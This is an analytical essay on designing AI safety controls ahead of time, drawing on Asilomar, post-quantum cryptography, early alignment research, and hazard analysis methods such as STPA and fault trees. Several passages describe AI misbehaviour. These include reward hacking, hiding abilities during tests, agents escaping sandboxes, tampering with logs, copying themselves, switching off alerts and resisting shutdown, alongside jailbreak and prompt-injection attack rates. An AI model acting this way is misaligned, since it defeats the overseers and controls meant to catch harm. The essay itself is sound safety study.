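In 1972 Paul Berg's group at Stanford joined DNA from a cancer-causing virus to DNA from *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium. They planned to put the result back into living bacteria, but Berg decided not to after another scientist raised concerns. The following year a new method made it much easier to combine DNA from any two organisms, and in July 1974 a committee under Berg asked scientists to pause some of these experiments. Grace reports that everyone complied.

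The pause lasted until February 1975, when scientists met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety guidelines. They agreed that riskier experiments needed stricter containment and that nobody should do certain experiments for the time being. The US National Institutes of Health made the guidelines a condition of funding, and companies followed them voluntarily.

The dangers of recombinant DNA discussed at the 1975 Asilomar conference turned out to be close to non-existent. Scientists still disagree about whether their colleagues should have known this at the time. Regulators relaxed the guidelines as evidence came in, and by 2015 few constraints remained. Asilomar's most useful result may have been the side effect of forcing researchers drawn in from other fields by the fast progress to learn how to handle microorganisms.

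It is unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. One of them was a strain of *E. coli* that supposedly could not survive outside the laboratory, but it was hardier than its makers believed. Grace imagines dangerous organisms escaping about once a month, and procedures that halve the chance of an outbreak. If an outbreak would cause only brief stomach aches, the procedures remove half the problem, but if it would destroy civilisation, they delay that by only about a month. Most AI controls are also partial, so their value depends heavily on whether people could recover from a failure.

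Asilomar is a weaker precedent for early AI safety work than its reputation suggests, because the scientists were discussing experiments they could already do. David Baltimore, one of the organisers, told Grace that they spent little time on dangers five or more years away. Asilomar is better evidence that a research field can pause briefly when its most respected members ask it to. The pause lasted about seven months and covered only some experiments.

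### Post-quantum cryptography

Cryptographers have a better record of acting early. In 1994 the mathematician Peter Shor devised a method that a large quantum computer could use to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the two main systems that protect online communication. Nobody could build such a computer, but an eavesdropper could record encrypted messages and read them decades later, so some secrets were already at risk.

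The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began looking for replacements in 2016. It invited cryptographers around the world to submit designs, received 82, and gave everyone years to attack them. The attacks eliminated some candidates that had looked strong. In 2022, for example, researchers broke SIKE, a design that had reached the fourth round, in about an hour on a single core of an ordinary computer. NIST published its first three standards in August 2024, including ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures that prove who sent something.

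People then had to install the post-quantum methods. Key agreement went fairly quickly once it started. A few companies make most of the world's browsers, and they could switch on the new method in an update. Cloudflare carries traffic for a large share of the world's websites, and at the start of 2024, under 3% of the user connections it tracked supported post-quantum encryption. By late October 2025, more than half of the human traffic it handled was using it, according to Cloudflare's *State of the post-quantum Internet in 2025* (2025). By December 2026 the figure was 73%, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). These figures don't cover the separate connections between Cloudflare and the websites' own servers.

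The move to quantum-resistant signatures has been much slower. Even the protected connections still relied on older certificates to prove a website's identity, so someone who could forge those certificates might impersonate a bank. *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (Ryan, 2026) explains that developers saw less urgency here because an attacker can record a message today and decrypt it later, but cannot forge a signature on a conversation that is already over. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) reports that a 2026 executive order moved the American government's deadline for its agencies to finish the whole transition from 2035 to 2030, which is still fourteen years after NIST began its work.

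The first serious test came from AI rather than a quantum computer. In a joint statement with OpenAI on 5 December, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that researchers at the two companies, while testing unreleased models, had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies did not say which systems were affected, but said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and that NIST's post-quantum standards do not share them because those standards rest on different mathematics. In *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, Tsai (2026) reposted a comment from Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, suggesting that "post-AI" might be a better name for the standards.

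So a control built for one threat was ready when another arrived. If NIST had started only after this discovery and worked at the same speed, it would have finished in 2034. A crash programme might have been faster, but NIST spent most of the project letting people try to break the designs, which is hard to rush.

The standards could not protect systems that had not yet adopted them, and after the discovery, companies hurried to finish work they had scheduled for years later. Cloudflare (2026) moved its deadline for completing the switch from 2029 to 2027, and Anthropic and OpenAI moved theirs from several years away to the first half of 2027. The National Security Agency told the operators of sensitive American systems to make an inventory of where they use the older methods, which they could have made at any time in the previous ten years, and to decide what to do about equipment that cannot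 be updated.

This also took some luck, because AI could have found a serious flaw in the new mathematics first. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* described an attack Claude found that significantly weakens HAWK, a post-quantum signature scheme. The model needed about 60 hours, according to eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Says Claude Found New Attacks on HAWK and Reduced-Round AES*. NIST was still evaluating HAWK as a candidate standard, so no working system depended on it.

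In November, Anthropic also shared a theoretical quantum attack on the type of mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. The attack is unrelated to the weaknesses Anthropic disclosed in December. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a group of cryptographers, it would currently take vastly more computation than earlier attacks that are already far beyond practical reach. The group advises people to continue the transition, combine schemes that rest on different mathematics, and build systems that let them replace a scheme quickly. The last recommendation is close to Collingridge's advice for technology in general.

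AI safety researchers have a harder task than the cryptographers did, because nobody has described what a highly capable AI would do as exactly as Shor described the attack. His description let people check a design against it on paper, without a quantum computer.

### Proofs, confinement and review boards

*Safety Engineering for Artificial General Intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2012) proposed a new engineering field for AI at or above human level. Its "grand challenge" was to develop a safety mechanism that would still work after thousands of generations of self-improvement. Ideally, each version of the AI would prove that it and its next upgrade were safe, and outsiders could check the proof. Yampolskiy and Fox acknowledged that this might be impossible. Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove in general that its own reasoning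 is sound, so an AI might be unable to prove the safety of a successor that reasons as it does.

No developer has such a proof for a leading model in 2026. Yampolskiy and Fox thought that if engineers designed an AGI from scratch, others could review its source code to see whether it was trustworthy. Developers instead trained neural networks, whose behaviour depends on billions of numbers that nobody wrote and nobody can read like a program. This is a clear case of nearsightedness, since the researchers understood the problem reasonably well but were wrong about what kind of system developers would build.

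Yampolskiy and Fox also discussed confinement, which means running an AI where it can exchange information with the outside world only in approved ways. In one version, people would ask only questions with a few fixed answers that a person could check. For instance, a scientist with two possible cancer cures could ask which to test first. A bad answer would waste some time, and a one-word reply would leave little room for a hidden message. Companies instead gave their models web browsers and command lines, though sandboxes, which are now standard for testing, still use the broader idea. Yampolskiy and Fox called confinement a stopgap that might fail against superintelligence, and the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 showed that it can fail much earlier.

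Third, they proposed expert boards, like those that review medical experiments, with the power to restrict or ban AGI research. Such boards never became normal practice, and the American government's voluntary review happens only after a model exists.

### MIRI's theoretical agenda

MIRI spent much of the 2010s studying how an ideal reasoner should make decisions, handle mathematical uncertainty and trust its successors. It set out these questions in a 2014 research agenda, later known as "agent foundations". The researchers hoped that a theory of these problems would apply to any advanced AI, however it was built.

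Safety work done in advance has produced some real mathematics. "Logical Induction", a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, gives a way to assign sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method also lets a reasoner come to trust its own future beliefs, which is part of what Löb's theorem makes difficult. But the algorithm is far too slow to use, and no leading developer trains or checks its models with it.

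A 2015 paper from MIRI and Oxford had more influence, mostly through the word "corrigible", which Nate Soares and colleagues used to describe an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it or switch it off. They tried to write down goals that would make an AI indifferent to being switched off, and found flaws in each attempt. For example, an AI that doesn't mind being switched off may also have no reason to keep its off switch working. AI companies now use the word when they describe how their models should behave, but they pursue corrigibility through training, without the guarantee that Soares and his colleagues were looking for.

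In December 2020, MIRI announced that a newer research programme, which it had started in 2017 and kept mostly private, had largely failed. In January 2024 it said that the field of alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time, and it shifted its main effort to policy and public communication. MIRI was judging the speed of the research more than whether the theory was wrong, so someone who expects superintelligence in the 2040s could reasonably accept its criticism of current methods and still want more people to work on the theory.

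### Work that researchers could test on existing systems

Three well-known papers from 2016 to 2018 did better, probably because people could try the ideas on existing systems. Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei co-wrote all three, so the papers are not independent evidence.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) used a cleaning robot to describe five problems. The robot might knock over a vase because its goal doesn't account for vases (side effects), or cover a mess so that it no longer sees one (reward hacking). It might try something dangerous while learning, such as putting a wet mop in a socket (unsafe exploration). It might behave badly in a place unlike the one where it trained (distributional shift). And people might be unable to check its work often enough to teach it properly (scalable oversight).

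The paper mainly named problems and described them in a shared form, and its suggested solutions have had mixed results. Researchers spent several years developing penalties for side effects, mostly in small simulated worlds, but developers of language models have made little visible use of them. Scalable oversight became a research field. Reward hacking, which Mills described in the models of 2026, is now an everyday problem. Naming a problem early did not solve it, but probably saved time once people saw it in real products.

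"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) led to the most widely used control of the group. Its method was meant to train an AI on goals that nobody could write down as a formula. People watched pairs of video clips, each a second or two long, of a simulated robot or a computer game and chose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learned to predict their choices, and the AI was then trained to raise the score that the reward model gave it. If the reward model gives clips A and B total scores of a and b, it predicts that a person will prefer A with probability eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ). Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. A simulated robot learned to do a backflip from roughly 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour.

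OpenAI applied the method to language models. In 2022, its evaluators preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November. Developers still train chatbots on preferences in 2026, although AI models now supply many of the judgments.

The method went from games to a product with millions of users in about five years. Its commercial benefit helped a great deal, because training that made models more useful as well as safer gave companies no reason to leave it out. Critics argue that this usefulness did harm by making chatbots popular and intensifying the race to build stronger systems. Christiano replied in 2023 that other people would probably have developed the method soon anyway. He may be right, but then the early work also deserves less credit.

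Early work on training AI with human feedback already showed the method's main weakness, which is that a model can learn to win people's approval without doing what they want. In one 2017 experiment, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it only appeared to be grasping it, and the human judges approved. In 2025 OpenAI withdrew a version of GPT-4o that flattered users, and traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

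Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, was meant for questions that people cannot judge unaided. Two AI systems argue for different answers, and a person decides who has won. They hoped that a lie would be harder to defend than to expose, because the honest side can keep narrowing the argument until it reaches a point that the judge can check. In theory, a judge who can check a single written argument can settle problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to verify, while a judge of a perfectly played debate can settle those in PSPACE, which contains NP and is probably much larger.

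In a simple first test of debate, a weak image classifier had to identify a handwritten digit from only six pixels. It was right 59% of the time with random pixels and 89% of the time when two debaters chose them. Researchers have since tested debate with language models, with some encouraging results, but no leading company has announced that it relies on debate to supervise a released model. One reason may be that much recent AI progress has been in coding and mathematics, which don't need a human judge.

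## How to work out which controls a future system would need

AI safety researchers have no description of the threat as exact as the one Shor gave cryptographers, but they can borrow a method called hazard analysis from aviation, nuclear power and other dangerous industries, where engineers use it to look for ways a system could cause harm before it is built. An analyst describes the system, which is the hard part when it doesn't exist yet, then traces the ways it could do harm and works out a control for each.

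### What researchers had specified by 2020

*The risks associated with Artificial General Intelligence* (McLean, Read and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the peer-reviewed journal articles on what could go wrong with AGI. A search of three databases in August 2020 returned 136 results. Removing duplicates, screening the rest and following up references left 16 articles. Eight were philosophical discussions, five used modelling, two assessed existing legal or risk-management standards, and one surveyed people's opinions.

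Only three of the 16 articles specified what the AGI did. One covered twelve occupations, including surgeon and truck driver, along with smart homes and self-driving vehicles. Another covered AGI in manufacturing, communications and technology. The third covered a malicious AGI, which describes the system's intent more than its task. The other 13 articles discussed AGI in general. They proposed many controls, including confinement, international regulation and a tax on AGI, but a general description gives an engineer little of the information needed to design controls. For example, an engineer could at least estimate how quickly an operator must be able to stop an AGI that flies an aircraft, but couldn't do so for an AGI whose task is unspecified.

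The review by McLean and colleagues leaves out a lot of relevant work because it excluded books, conference papers and preprints, where AI researchers publish much of their work. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", which uses the specific example of a cleaning robot, would not have qualified. But journals are where one would expect to find formal risk assessments, and the review found few.

### System-Theoretic Process Analysis, step by step

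Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed the best-known method for filling this gap, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). She treats an accident as a failure to keep a system within safe limits, which can happen even when every part works as its designers intended. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, set out the method in four steps. (STPA's term for a command such as "stop" is a "control action", which is much narrower than a safety control.)

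To illustrate the steps, suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to manage its customer records. The agent could delete all of them in five minutes. Monitoring software sends an alert when a large deletion begins, and a human reviewer has a button that stops the agent.

**Step 1: name the losses.** The shop's managers decide which outcomes they cannot accept, such as losing the records for good. The analyst then looks for hazards, which are states of the system that could lead to a loss if conditions were bad enough. One hazard is that the agent is deleting records the shop still needs. Turning the hazard round gives three requirements:

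- The agent must not delete records that the shop needs.
- If it starts to, someone or something must stop it before it finishes.
- If it finishes anyway, the shop must be able to recover the records.

**Step 2 is to draw who controls what, and with what feedback.** The reviewer can tell the agent to start, pause or stop, and the agent can give commands to the database. Alerts and activity logs go back up to the reviewer. A manager above the reviewer sets the rules for using the stop button. The analyst also notes what each controller believes about the level below, because a reviewer who wrongly thinks the agent has no permission to delete anything will read an alert differently.

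The 2026 essay *Engineering a Safer World*, named after Leveson's book, provides a checklist for this step. Anyone in charge of a system needs to be able to sense what is happening, understand it, decide what to do and act. The essay also recommends following the chain of control upwards, beyond the company's managers to regulators, courts and the public.

**Step 3: find the unsafe commands.** The analyst considers four standard ways each command in the drawing could lead to a hazard.

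| How a command can be unsafe | What could happen at the shop |
|---|---|
| Nobody gives it when it would prevent harm | The reviewer mistakes the deletion for routine maintenance and lets it continue |
| Someone gives it when it causes harm | The reviewer stops the agent halfway through a legitimate transfer, leaving both copies incomplete |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The reviewer presses stop after the records have gone |
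| It ends too soon or lasts too long | The reviewer pauses the agent but lets it resume before anyone knows what went wrong |

**Step 4: writing the scenarios behind them.** Suppose the analyst wants to know why a stop command might come too late. In one scenario, the alert waits in a queue for 10 minutes, then the reviewer spends 6 minutes reading the agent's recent activity and 4 minutes getting the manager's permission. The stop command arrives after 20 minutes, which is 15 minutes after the agent finished and too late to prevent the loss. Someone who tested each part separately would find nothing wrong, because the software noticed the deletion, the reviewer made the right decision and the button works.

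The analyst then uses the scenario to work out which control is needed. Noticing, deciding and acting must together take less time than the harm, which rules out some obvious candidates. The response would still take 16 minutes without the manager's permission, or 10 if every stage were twice as fast, and people are unlikely to respond reliably in under five. The shop could instead have its database hold any large deletion for 30 minutes after the alert, which would give the reviewer 10 minutes to spare. The monitoring software could also pause the agent automatically, although false alarms would then interrupt legitimate work. Backups that the agent cannot reach would meet the third requirement even if every other control failed.

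These controls also differ in how well they would suit a future agent. If next year's agent can delete the records in five seconds, the 30-minute hold will work as well as before, provided the agent cannot bypass it, but even a faster review team would be too slow. When nobody knows how capable a system will be, it makes sense to favour controls that don't depend on its capability.

### Delays and drift at an AI company

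In *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025) applied Leveson's approach to a very simple arrangement in which a person supervises a system that contains an AI. They produced a table of ways the person could lose control, as prompts for anyone analysing a real system. They expected commands with the wrong timing or duration to be particularly hard to prevent, because an AI may act much faster than its supervisor. A supervisor who is too slow to react would have to predict what the AI will do, and may predict poorly.

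Other entries are more about the supervisor's beliefs and incentives. The supervisor may think the AI is weaker than it is, perhaps because it hid its abilities during testing. Or the supervisor may know the AI should be switched off but leave it running because the business depends on it. An organisation may also relax a control after a period when it avoided incidents only by luck. The team tried the table on an imaginary intelligence agency that uses AI agents to look for bomb threats in chat messages, and found it easy to use. That is fairly weak evidence, since the people who wrote the prompts also tested them.

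In June 2026, Carlucci and colleagues examined a more detailed case, an AI company whose own staff use a coding agent. No company had published its complete arrangements, so they built a generic example from company reports, safety policies and legislation. They assumed it had many of the controls one would hope for, including sandboxes, automated monitoring and human code review.

One of the eight hazards they identified is that the agent works faster than people can notice a problem and intervene. According to the documents they used, OpenAI's human reviewers see a flagged case about 30 minutes after the agent has finished. The safety team in the analysis might therefore order a shutdown too late to prevent the damage, as in the shop. The researchers concluded that oversight must be faster than the agent for any action that matters to safety. Where it isn't, something must slow the agent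 down or hold its output until the reviewers catch up.

Stopping the agent in time might not be enough either. A shutdown could fail because harmful code has already passed into other automated systems, because the agent has started separate processes that continue without it, or because the shutdown procedure needs the agent's cooperation. These causes suggest quite different controls. For example, a faster reviewer would not stop a process the agent had left running.

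The same researchers used a companion method to check whether the published policies were complete. They found that the policies name a role with the authority to temporarily expand a model's use before a full audit, but no role with the authority to restrict it. Someone inside these companies may well have that authority. But analysts can find this kind of gap from a document alone, long before there is a model to test, and it would be easy to fix.

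Controls can also weaken gradually without anyone making an obvious mistake. To study this, Carlucci and colleagues used the Functional Resonance Analysis Method, in which an analyst looks at how ordinary variations in people's work combine. They described four patterns:

- Staff grant exceptions to permissions, remove alerts that have never caught anything, and review more code with the same number of people. Each decision is reasonable, but together they weaken several controls at once.
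- The company switches to a more capable model overnight while its monitoring is still tuned to the old one.
- Code and tests written by the agent accumulate until reviewers are judging its new work against its old work. Any consistent bias it has becomes part of the standard.
- The agent submits an explanation with its code, so a reviewer tends to check whether the two match and may not ask whether the code is a good idea.

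The first pattern is the most worrying for anyone who relies on several layers of control. Layers help because one may catch what another misses, so they help much less if the same pressure to work faster weakens all of them. Barrett and colleagues make a similar point, drawing on Leveson's work on accidents, and recommend regular audits and a safety check whenever the system changes. For a coding agent, an auditor could track the time from alert to intervention, the number and age of permission exceptions, and the amount of agent-written code per reviewer.

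Nobody has confirmed from inside a company that these four patterns occur. The public documents describe how people are supposed to work, which may be quite different from how they actually work. The analysis also depends on the analysts' judgement, and another team could draw a different diagram and find different hazards. A language model generated about 250 scenarios, and a second instance of the model grouped them into roughly 30 types. The researchers checked the output, but warn that using the model may have skewed which scenarios they considered.

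### A combat aircraft that nobody has built

Both studies concern systems that people could build now. Barrett and colleagues leave open whether their framework would work for AGI or superintelligence. If people could not control such a system at all, there would be no effective arrangement of commands and feedback to draw. They add that finding this out would be useful, because the designers would then know not to build the system.

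Human-factors researchers have tried to get further by giving an imaginary AGI a specific job. In *When tomorrow comes* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2024), the AGI runs an uncrewed combat aircraft system in an "envisioned world". The team used two methods that involve mapping the system and then deliberately introducing faults into the map.

The first method is Work Domain Analysis Broken Nodes. An analyst maps the system in layers, from its purposes and values, through the functions that serve them, down to physical equipment, and then works out what would happen if each item, or node, failed. In the second method, Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork Broken Links, the analyst maps networks of tasks, of people and machines, and of the information they exchange, and then breaks the connections instead of the nodes. For example, the analyst might cut the link that would carry news of a ceasefire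 to the aircraft and consider what the aircraft would do next.

The team sorted the risks into five categories: sub-optimal performance, goal alignment, super-intelligence, over-control and enfeeblement. (Enfeeblement usually means that people depend on a machine so much that they can no longer manage without it.) They concluded that the existing processes for designing defence equipment could handle most of the sub-optimal performance risks. Goal alignment and super-intelligence risks were new to conventional safety management. The team wanted further work on controls for the risks these processes could not handle. They divided those controls among developers, the AGI itself and the wider system, as the 2019 article in The Conversation had done.

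An earlier version of the study, *It's risk, Jim, but not as we know it* (Salmon, McLean and colleagues, 2022), uses only the broken-nodes method and explains why the new categories matter. The most critical risks came from an AGI that pursued its goals at the expense of the system's other values, or that became too intelligent for people to manage, rather than from an aircraft that performed badly. An aircraft that destroys every target might score very well on a test of accuracy even if it ignores the danger to civilians.

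This division is useful for planning because it shows which problems a defence ministry can leave to its existing engineers. It is less useful for the new problems. Analysts can assume that the AGI ignores civilian safety and work out what would follow, but they cannot learn from that assumption how an AGI would come to have such goals or what training would prevent it.

*Forecasting emergent risks in advanced AI systems* (McLean, King and colleagues, 2023) applied the broken-links method to an imaginary AGI that manages a road transport system. The study identified 363 risks to the system's stated goals of safety, efficiency, environmental sustainability and economic performance. It also found risks outside those goals, including that the AGI might remove itself from human control or act to preserve itself. The list is thorough, but its length probably reflects the number of links in the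 diagram as much as the danger. A road authority could not develop 363 controls at once, so it would still need a way to decide which to develop first.

### Fault trees

A fault tree shows how events could combine to cause a disaster. The analyst puts the disaster at the top and works down through what would have to happen first. An AND gate means everything beneath it has to happen, and an OR gate means any one thing is enough. Engineers first used fault trees on a large scale in the American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 to estimate the chance of a catastrophic nuclear accident.

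Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, drew a fault tree for an AI that improves itself, gains a decisive advantage over humanity and uses it to cause a global catastrophe. (This is Anthony Barrett. The lead author of the 2025 STPA paper is Steve Barrett.) Six conditions must all hold:

1. Superintelligence through self-improvement is possible.
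2. People build an AI that can start the process.
3. Containment fails.
4. People fail to make the AI's goals safe.
5. The AI does not make its own goals safe.
6. Nothing deters it from acting on unsafe goals.

An AND gate is encouraging for anyone planning controls because the catastrophe requires every condition under the gate, and reliably preventing any one of them would prevent it. The tree also shows where each control would act. Review boards could stop a dangerous project at the second condition, confinement addresses the third, and much safety research addresses the fourth.

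Barrett and Baum treated each condition as either true or false because they thought estimating probabilities rigorously would take much more research. A quick estimate could be far wrong. If, for illustration, each of the six conditions had a 50% chance and they were independent, the chance of all six would be 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. If they always occurred together, it would be 50%, about thirty times higher. Independence is a poor assumption here because an AI's abilities tend to improve together, as Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, a paper based on a workshop with 22 experts. An AI good enough at deception to get out of containment might also be good at hiding unsafe goals from the people trying to correct them.

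Carlucci and colleagues decided against fault trees because the method traces an accident to parts that failed and assumes a clear triggering event. At the shop, no part failed. An analyst could add "the stop command arrives too late" to a fault tree, but would have to think of it first, and STPA's four standard questions prompt the analyst to do so. Loss of control may also happen too gradually to have a trigger. Earlier analyses of AI with fault trees and similar diagrams mostly left out gradual loss of control. In their 2023 review of risk-assessment techniques, *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, Koessler and Schuett criticised an earlier survey by Barrett and Baum for covering only the scenario in which one extremely capable AI escapes human control.

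The objection is a good reason not to rely on fault trees alone, but they are still useful. The 2016 tree shows "containment fails" as a single box, and STPA is well suited to finding the many possible causes that box leaves out. An STPA list doesn't show which hazards must coincide to cause a disaster, but a fault tree does. An analyst could reasonably draw the tree first and then use STPA on the boxes that matter most.

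### How the analysis can go wrong

Every diagram contains assumptions about the system, and for a future AI some of them will be wrong. If someone had analysed AGI in 2012 using the ideas of Yampolskiy and Fox, the diagram would probably have included an inspector who reads the source code, but the code would have contained nothing useful to the inspector. One precaution is to repeat the analysis for several different kinds of AI and give priority to the controls that keep appearing. Jackson and colleagues recommend something similar for risk estimates. Two models may give different estimates of the expected damage but rank two controls in the same order, and that ranking may be enough to act on.

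Analysts also have to consider that an AI might try to defeat them, a possibility that most hazard analysts, such as those studying chemical plants, have been able to ignore. As *Engineering a Safer World* explains, an AI could act on any level of the hierarchy that is supposed to control it. It could tamper with logs, copy itself to an unmonitored location, or influence the politicians who write the rules. The Functional Resonance Analysis Method is weak here because it assumes that people and systems are doing their best. STPA can include an agent that deceives its supervisors, but the analyst has to treat every line of feedback as one that the AI might corrupt. At the shop, the analyst would need to ask what would happen if the agent switched off the alert before deleting anything.

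Diagrams are also static, while attackers change tactics, defenders respond and AI models improve, sometimes within days. Jackson and colleagues say that an analyst can build such changes into a risk model, but only by adding many more uncertain quantities. Analysts could instead keep the model simple and redo it often, but the workshop's participants doubted that the field had the resources to update it that often.

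The lack of probabilities limits what a hazard analysis can establish. Carlucci and colleagues declined to rank their hazards because no catastrophic loss of control has happened and companies do not publish the records needed to estimate the probabilities. A rough estimate may still be good enough for choosing between two controls, but it is much less suitable for declaring a system safe, because any scenario the analyst left out makes the total risk look lower than it is. Hazard analysis can therefore identify missing controls but cannot show that the list of controls is complete.

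Checking the results is harder still. An insurer can compare a model of flood risk with records of past floods, but Jackson and colleagues note that no such records exist for AI catastrophes, which the models are meant to help prevent. Analysts can at least test how much the answer changes when they vary an uncertain input, although a model can pass that test and still be wrong.

Smaller incidents offer a partial check. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about a month after the June 2026 analysis of a coding agent, and the analysis matches the incident only in part. One of its scenario types, an agent that meets a restriction and finds another way round, fits an escape from a sandbox quite well. But Carlucci and colleagues had drawn the system boundary around the developer, to keep the work manageable, and had looked at agents that staff use for coding rather than models under test.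 All six losses on their list were the developer's own, such as lost revenue, reputation or control of its code, so harm to another company would have counted only indirectly. A planner who copied that boundary could easily have left out the controls that Hugging Face needed.

A company can check some of the numbers without waiting for an incident. For example, it can stage a false alarm about an agent it already uses and time how long someone takes to stop the agent.

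## Which controls are still undeveloped

A hazard analysis lists the controls that a system would need. As of late 2026, AI developers can rely on a few of these controls for specific purposes. They also use many that fail in known ways or whose failure rate nobody knows. The rest have been named, but specialists have no accepted method for implementing them.

Controls are undeveloped for different reasons. In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) looked for unsolved problems at each stage of risk management, from planning to mitigation, and sorted them by cause:

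- Missing science means that researchers don't know how to do something, or don't agree on how. For example, nobody knows how to confirm that a large model has the goals its developer intended.
- Conflict with established practice means that AI does not fit the procedures other industries use, or that AI developers do something different. A manufacturer normally starts by writing down what its product is for. That is easy for an insulin pump, but people use a chatbot for almost anything.
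- Known methods not applied means that people agree on what to do and somebody hasn't done it, as when a company monitors most of its AI agents but misses a few.

Some controls are undeveloped because the science is missing, and only these need new research. Others conflict with established practice, which is mostly for standards bodies, regulators and developers to resolve. The rest use known methods that need money, staff or a law to be applied. A planner who puts all three kinds on a research agenda will assign scientists to problems that managers could solve.

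Ziosi and colleagues warn that their list is illustrative, and that an area may have few listed problems because people understand it too poorly to identify them. The same caution applies to any attempt to sort the controls.

| Control | State in late 2026 | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters, against accidents and casual misuse | Working and in use | Known methods not applied by every developer |
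| Withdrawing a model that runs only on its developer's computers | Working and in use | None, unless someone steals a copy |
| Refusals and filters, against determined attackers | In use but unreliable | Missing science |
| Measuring dangerous abilities | In use but unreliable | Missing science |
| Monitoring | In use but unreliable | Missing science |
| Isolating agents during tests | In use but unreliable | Known methods not applied; missing science for stronger agents |
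| Stopping an agent before it does damage | In use but unreliable | Known methods not applied |
| Interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) | In use but unreliable | Missing science |
| Oversight of AI used inside laboratories | In use but unreliable | Known methods not applied |
| Estimating the risk of losing control | No accepted method | Missing science |
| Setting an acceptable level of risk | No accepted method | Conflict with established practice |
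| Safeguards for models with public weights | No accepted method | Missing science |
| Stopping a system that resists | No accepted method | Missing science |
| Assurance that a model's goals are as intended | No accepted method | Missing science |
| Formal verification of a large model | No accepted method | Missing science |

Several controls face more than one obstacle, and people could reasonably disagree about which is the main one.

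### Measuring risk and deciding how much to accept

Developers are better at measuring what a model can do than at estimating how likely it is to cause a catastrophe, but even abilities are getting harder to measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports this difficulty in measuring the abilities that matter most for speeding up AI research.

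An early-warning threshold gives little warning if well-informed people cannot tell whether a model has crossed it. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is an example. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

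More access might not have settled the question. METR had already seen extensive non-public data, and *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) explains that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations. Other scientists have even less evidence, because Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors.

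Methods for estimating the risk of losing control are less developed. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether increasingly powerful AI might try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on those tests. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) adds that companies' safety claims are too imprecise to verify or disprove. She would like outside investigators to spend less effort checking these claims and more producing and publishing evidence that other scientists can judge for themselves.

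The probability of a catastrophe cannot be estimated from experience alone. Suppose a regulator wanted to be 95% confident that the chance of a catastrophe was below one in a thousand per year. If every year were an independent trial with the same risk, it would take about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show this. Nuclear engineers have the same problem and partly solve it by combining the measured failure rates of pumps, valves and other parts. AI developers have no comparable records for the events that could combine to cause a loss of control, such as a model hiding what it is doing.

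Someone also has to decide how much risk is acceptable. In 2025, twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks, documents that describe how they will manage risks from more capable models. Bengio and colleagues found that these frameworks typically lack explicit numerical limits on risk, unlike the rules in aviation or nuclear power. The numbers in some frameworks are scores on tests of ability. For example, a company might require more security once a model answers 70% of a set of virology questions correctly, whereas a nuclear regulator would ask how likely a serious accident is in a year.

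Better measurement would help regulators apply a limit on risk, but it can't determine what the limit should be. That depends on how much danger people will accept in return for the benefits of AI, and on who gets to decide. Companies now mostly choose their own limits.

### Safeguards against misuse

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that check what users send and what the model writes back. Bengio and colleagues describe these filters as very effective at reducing accidental harm and misuse, though the filters need extra computing power and some attacks get past them. Many leading models also resist most well-known tricks for getting around refusals. These safeguards are enough to stop someone who asks a dangerous question out of curiosity and gives up when the model declines.

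Controls against determined attackers are still undeveloped. Nearly every leading developer uses adversarial training, which means attacking its own model and then training it to handle those attacks. But developers need an example of a weakness before they can train against it, so attackers who find a new one have the advantage. One public project collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on leading models. Attackers can also split a harmful task into several innocent-looking questions, so that no single message triggers a filter.

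A modest weakness becomes much more serious when an attacker can keep trying. Developers often report how many attacks succeed within ten attempts. For prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material the model will read, the reported rates fell between May 2024 and August 2025 but remained relatively high. If each attempt had a 5% chance of working and the attempts were independent, an attacker would have about a 40% chance of succeeding within ten attempts and would almost certainly succeed within a hundred. This is one reason to monitor accounts as well as individual messages, since a company can suspend a user who keeps trying.

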